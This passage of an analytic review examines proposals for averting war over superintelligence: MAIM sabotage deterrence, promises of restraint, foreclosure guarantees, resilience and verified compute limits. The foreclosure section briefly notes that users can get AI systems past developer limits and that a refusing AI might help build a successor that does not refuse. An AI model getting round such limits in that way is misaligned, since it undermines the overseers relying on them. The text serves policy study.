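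They also object that retaliation is less reliable, and the attacker harder to identify, under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this comparison is mistaken because saboteurs would act before a project was finished rather than retaliate after an attack. A state might therefore hold back because it expected sabotage, even if it could not tell who would carry it out. But a victim that can't identify the saboteur might retaliate against the wrong country.

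In his review, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how MAIM could fail even if every step in the argument is more likely than not.

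### Whether the response would stay below nuclear war

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view once they understand what superintelligence could do. If only the saboteur accepted it, that state might not expect retaliation, while the victim would see an unprovoked attack and feel bound to respond.

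Cyber attacks seem least likely to lead to nuclear war, because states already carry them out against each other. Missiles would be far more dangerous. Delaney notes that China apparently could not fire its long-range missiles at the United States without leaving Americans unsure whether they were nuclear. Officers who saw them approaching would have minutes to guess what they carried. Building data centres in remote places would save civilian lives if they were attacked, but American missile silos are in remote places too, and an attack on a data centre near them could look like a disarming first strike.

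Hendrycks and Khoja hope that gradual escalation would show a racing state how serious its rivals were before anyone used missiles. They also warn that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI. If so, a leading state that secured its laboratories against hackers might leave some rivals with only violent ways to stop it. MAIM is most plausible as an account of spying and deniable cyber attacks, and it offers little assurance about what would happen if those failed.

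### Promises from the leading state

Patell and Guest propose that the leading state show restraint by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. This proposal directly addresses the commitment problem. Although private companies lead American AI development, Patell and Guest write mainly about the American government because rivals may not distinguish between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as part of American state power.

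The leading state could send a costly signal, a sacrifice large enough to reveal something about its intentions to rivals. Patell and Guest show that this would not work if the state made the sacrifice in advance, regardless of what it did later. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. If giving up something worth 5 would prevent the war, both kinds of government would do it. If they had to give up 12, the restrained government would rather accept the war, while the aggressive one would still make the sacrifice because it expects to gain 50 later. Requiring a larger sacrifice would therefore deter the restrained government before the aggressive one.

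A penalty for breaking a promise works better. If it cost 60 to break the promise, even the aggressive government in this example would keep it. But Patell and Guest describe two obstacles, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. A power shift could make domination worth 500 instead of 50, or make the penalty easy to bear, so the promise would no longer restrain anyone. A type shift occurs when new leaders take over or existing ones become more aggressive. In the simplest version of their model, a rival that trusts the present government holds back from preventive war only if

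$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive, $c$ is what the rival would lose by fighting a preventive war, and $V_B$ is what it would lose by being dominated. If $c$ is 20 and $V_B$ is 100, the rival attacks once it thinks $p$ is above 20%. If American retaliation raised $c$ to 90, the rival would tolerate a $p$ of up to 90%. Reassurance therefore does not have to lower the rival's estimate of $p$ as far while nuclear deterrence still works.

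A penalty large enough to make a president keep a promise of restraint is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if they gained from it. Congress could tighten its control over the use of force, but the law would have to be worded to cover an AI-assisted first strike. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such a strike might do neither.

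A more speculative idea is to put many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive American government might try to recover them by force, but it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time.

### Removing the option of domination

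Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination extremely difficult or impossible. Developers could build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to. They could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave.

Engineers could also build limits into weapons. For example, a missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace, or a weapon could stay locked until an enemy attacked. The limit on location would be easier to enforce, because the missile would only need to determine its own position, while a rule against striking first would require a computer to determine who had started the war.

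Rivals would find most of these guarantees hard to check. China would have to confirm that every powerful American AI it knew about obeyed the limits, and that the United States had no others. Users can still get AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might help build a successor that did not refuse, or contribute to ordinary research that later produced a weapon. Limits on weapons are also dangerous, because an enemy could use false data to keep the weapons locked during a real attack.

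Restraint doesn't have to be completely convincing if rivals already doubt that AI will bring dominance. Slightly reducing their fear until they can catch up may be enough. But some measures could increase the fear of a disarming strike. Patell and Guest suggest closer oversight of the secret programmes that might develop AI-derived weapons, though they admit this could persuade rivals that such weapons were coming.

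### Making an attack less useful

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts measures for preventing attacks into denial, punishment and inducement. Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by protecting a data centre. Punishment makes an attack harmful to the attacker, for example through a threat to retaliate if the data centre is destroyed. Inducement makes peace more attractive, for example by sharing the benefits of AI.

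*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies mainly on denial. The name comes from nuclear forces that can "ride out" an attack. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible. They do not propose a way to win the race or slow it down.

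Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with mutual assurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also follow foreign AI progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and protect parts of its AI industry. It would prepare the rest of society for cyber attacks, engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards. In his view, the Cold War did not turn into direct war between the superpowers because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to launch one.

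He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Researchers would still have to test discoveries, and factories would have to make new products, so there would be no single moment when either country had lost. If he is right, both would have time to find and repair weaknesses. But if AI research accelerated as sharply as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a state might finish its defences too late.

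Protecting data centres can also alarm a rival. Suppose a government fortifies its data centres and halves the chance that sabotage would succeed. If its rival sees this as preparation for a bid for dominance and doubles its estimate of that danger, sabotage is as tempting as before. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave data centres unprotected for this reason, while Mazarr thinks their vulnerability would invite attack. Both effects are plausible. Promises of restraint would make protection look less threatening.

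Governments could avoid much of this problem by protecting their nuclear forces first. Hidden missile trucks and command links that share no software help a state retaliate without helping it build a superintelligence. American planners who hope to limit the damage from a nuclear war would dislike better protection for China's missiles, but it would give Beijing less reason to fear an American breakthrough and therefore less reason to attack early.

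Resilience reduces the benefit of striking first, so it helps against both planned attacks and panic in a crisis. It could worsen false confidence if leaders came to believe their defences would let them survive a nuclear war, and it does not stop the race to superintelligence.

### Agreeing on limits

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt to AI development would fail because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that states could verify limits on the most advanced systems, though not on every use of AI. He thinks the United States and China could agree on some standards because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI or have it stolen by terrorists.

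Brundage also suggests that both countries might benefit from having secure AI laboratories, just as each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded. This conflicts with MAIM, because secure laboratories are harder to watch and sabotage. Delaney's list of policies that would suit MAIM includes avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity, although weaker security would also help thieves.

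Verification would start with AI chips. Only a few companies make the best ones, the largest data centres are easy to see, and a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second. Inspectors could therefore try to account for how a country had used most of its computing power and keep the unexplained remainder small. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 200 units of computing power for three months, and inspectors can't account for 50 units. A secret run on those 50 would take a year. If developers found a way to train the same model with a third of the computing power, the secret run would take only four months. Inspectors would therefore have to keep reducing the remainder as training methods became more efficient.

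Inspectors could not tell from outside whether a data centre was doing military or civilian work. Brundage hopes that special hardware could confirm facts about an AI system without revealing its secrets, but this still needs research, and past arms control agreements took years to prepare. Other contributors to Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. They propose an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

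A state that broke an agreement could first lose access to new chips or have its existing ones switched off remotely. Trade sanctions could follow, and in extreme cases a group of states could threaten force. Brundage distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the states would be responding to a breach of known rules. Clear rules would give MAIM a better trigger, but enforcing them against a nuclear power would carry the same danger of escalation.

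States would also need a way to measure AI capability in order to limit it. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. A limit on perplexity might push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

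A perplexity limit that both the United States and China could check would make a sudden leap in AI less likely, and so reduce the fear of being overtaken. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but a nuclear-armed rival mainly needs to know whether an AI could find its submarines or break into its command links. A model might get better at such tasks while its perplexity stayed within the limit. Beijing would also have to trust American companies' measurements of their unreleased models.

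A limit on American laboratories alone would give China time to catch up or move ahead. China would be less afraid, but the United States would then expect to be overtaken, and some of its officials might start to consider an early attack.
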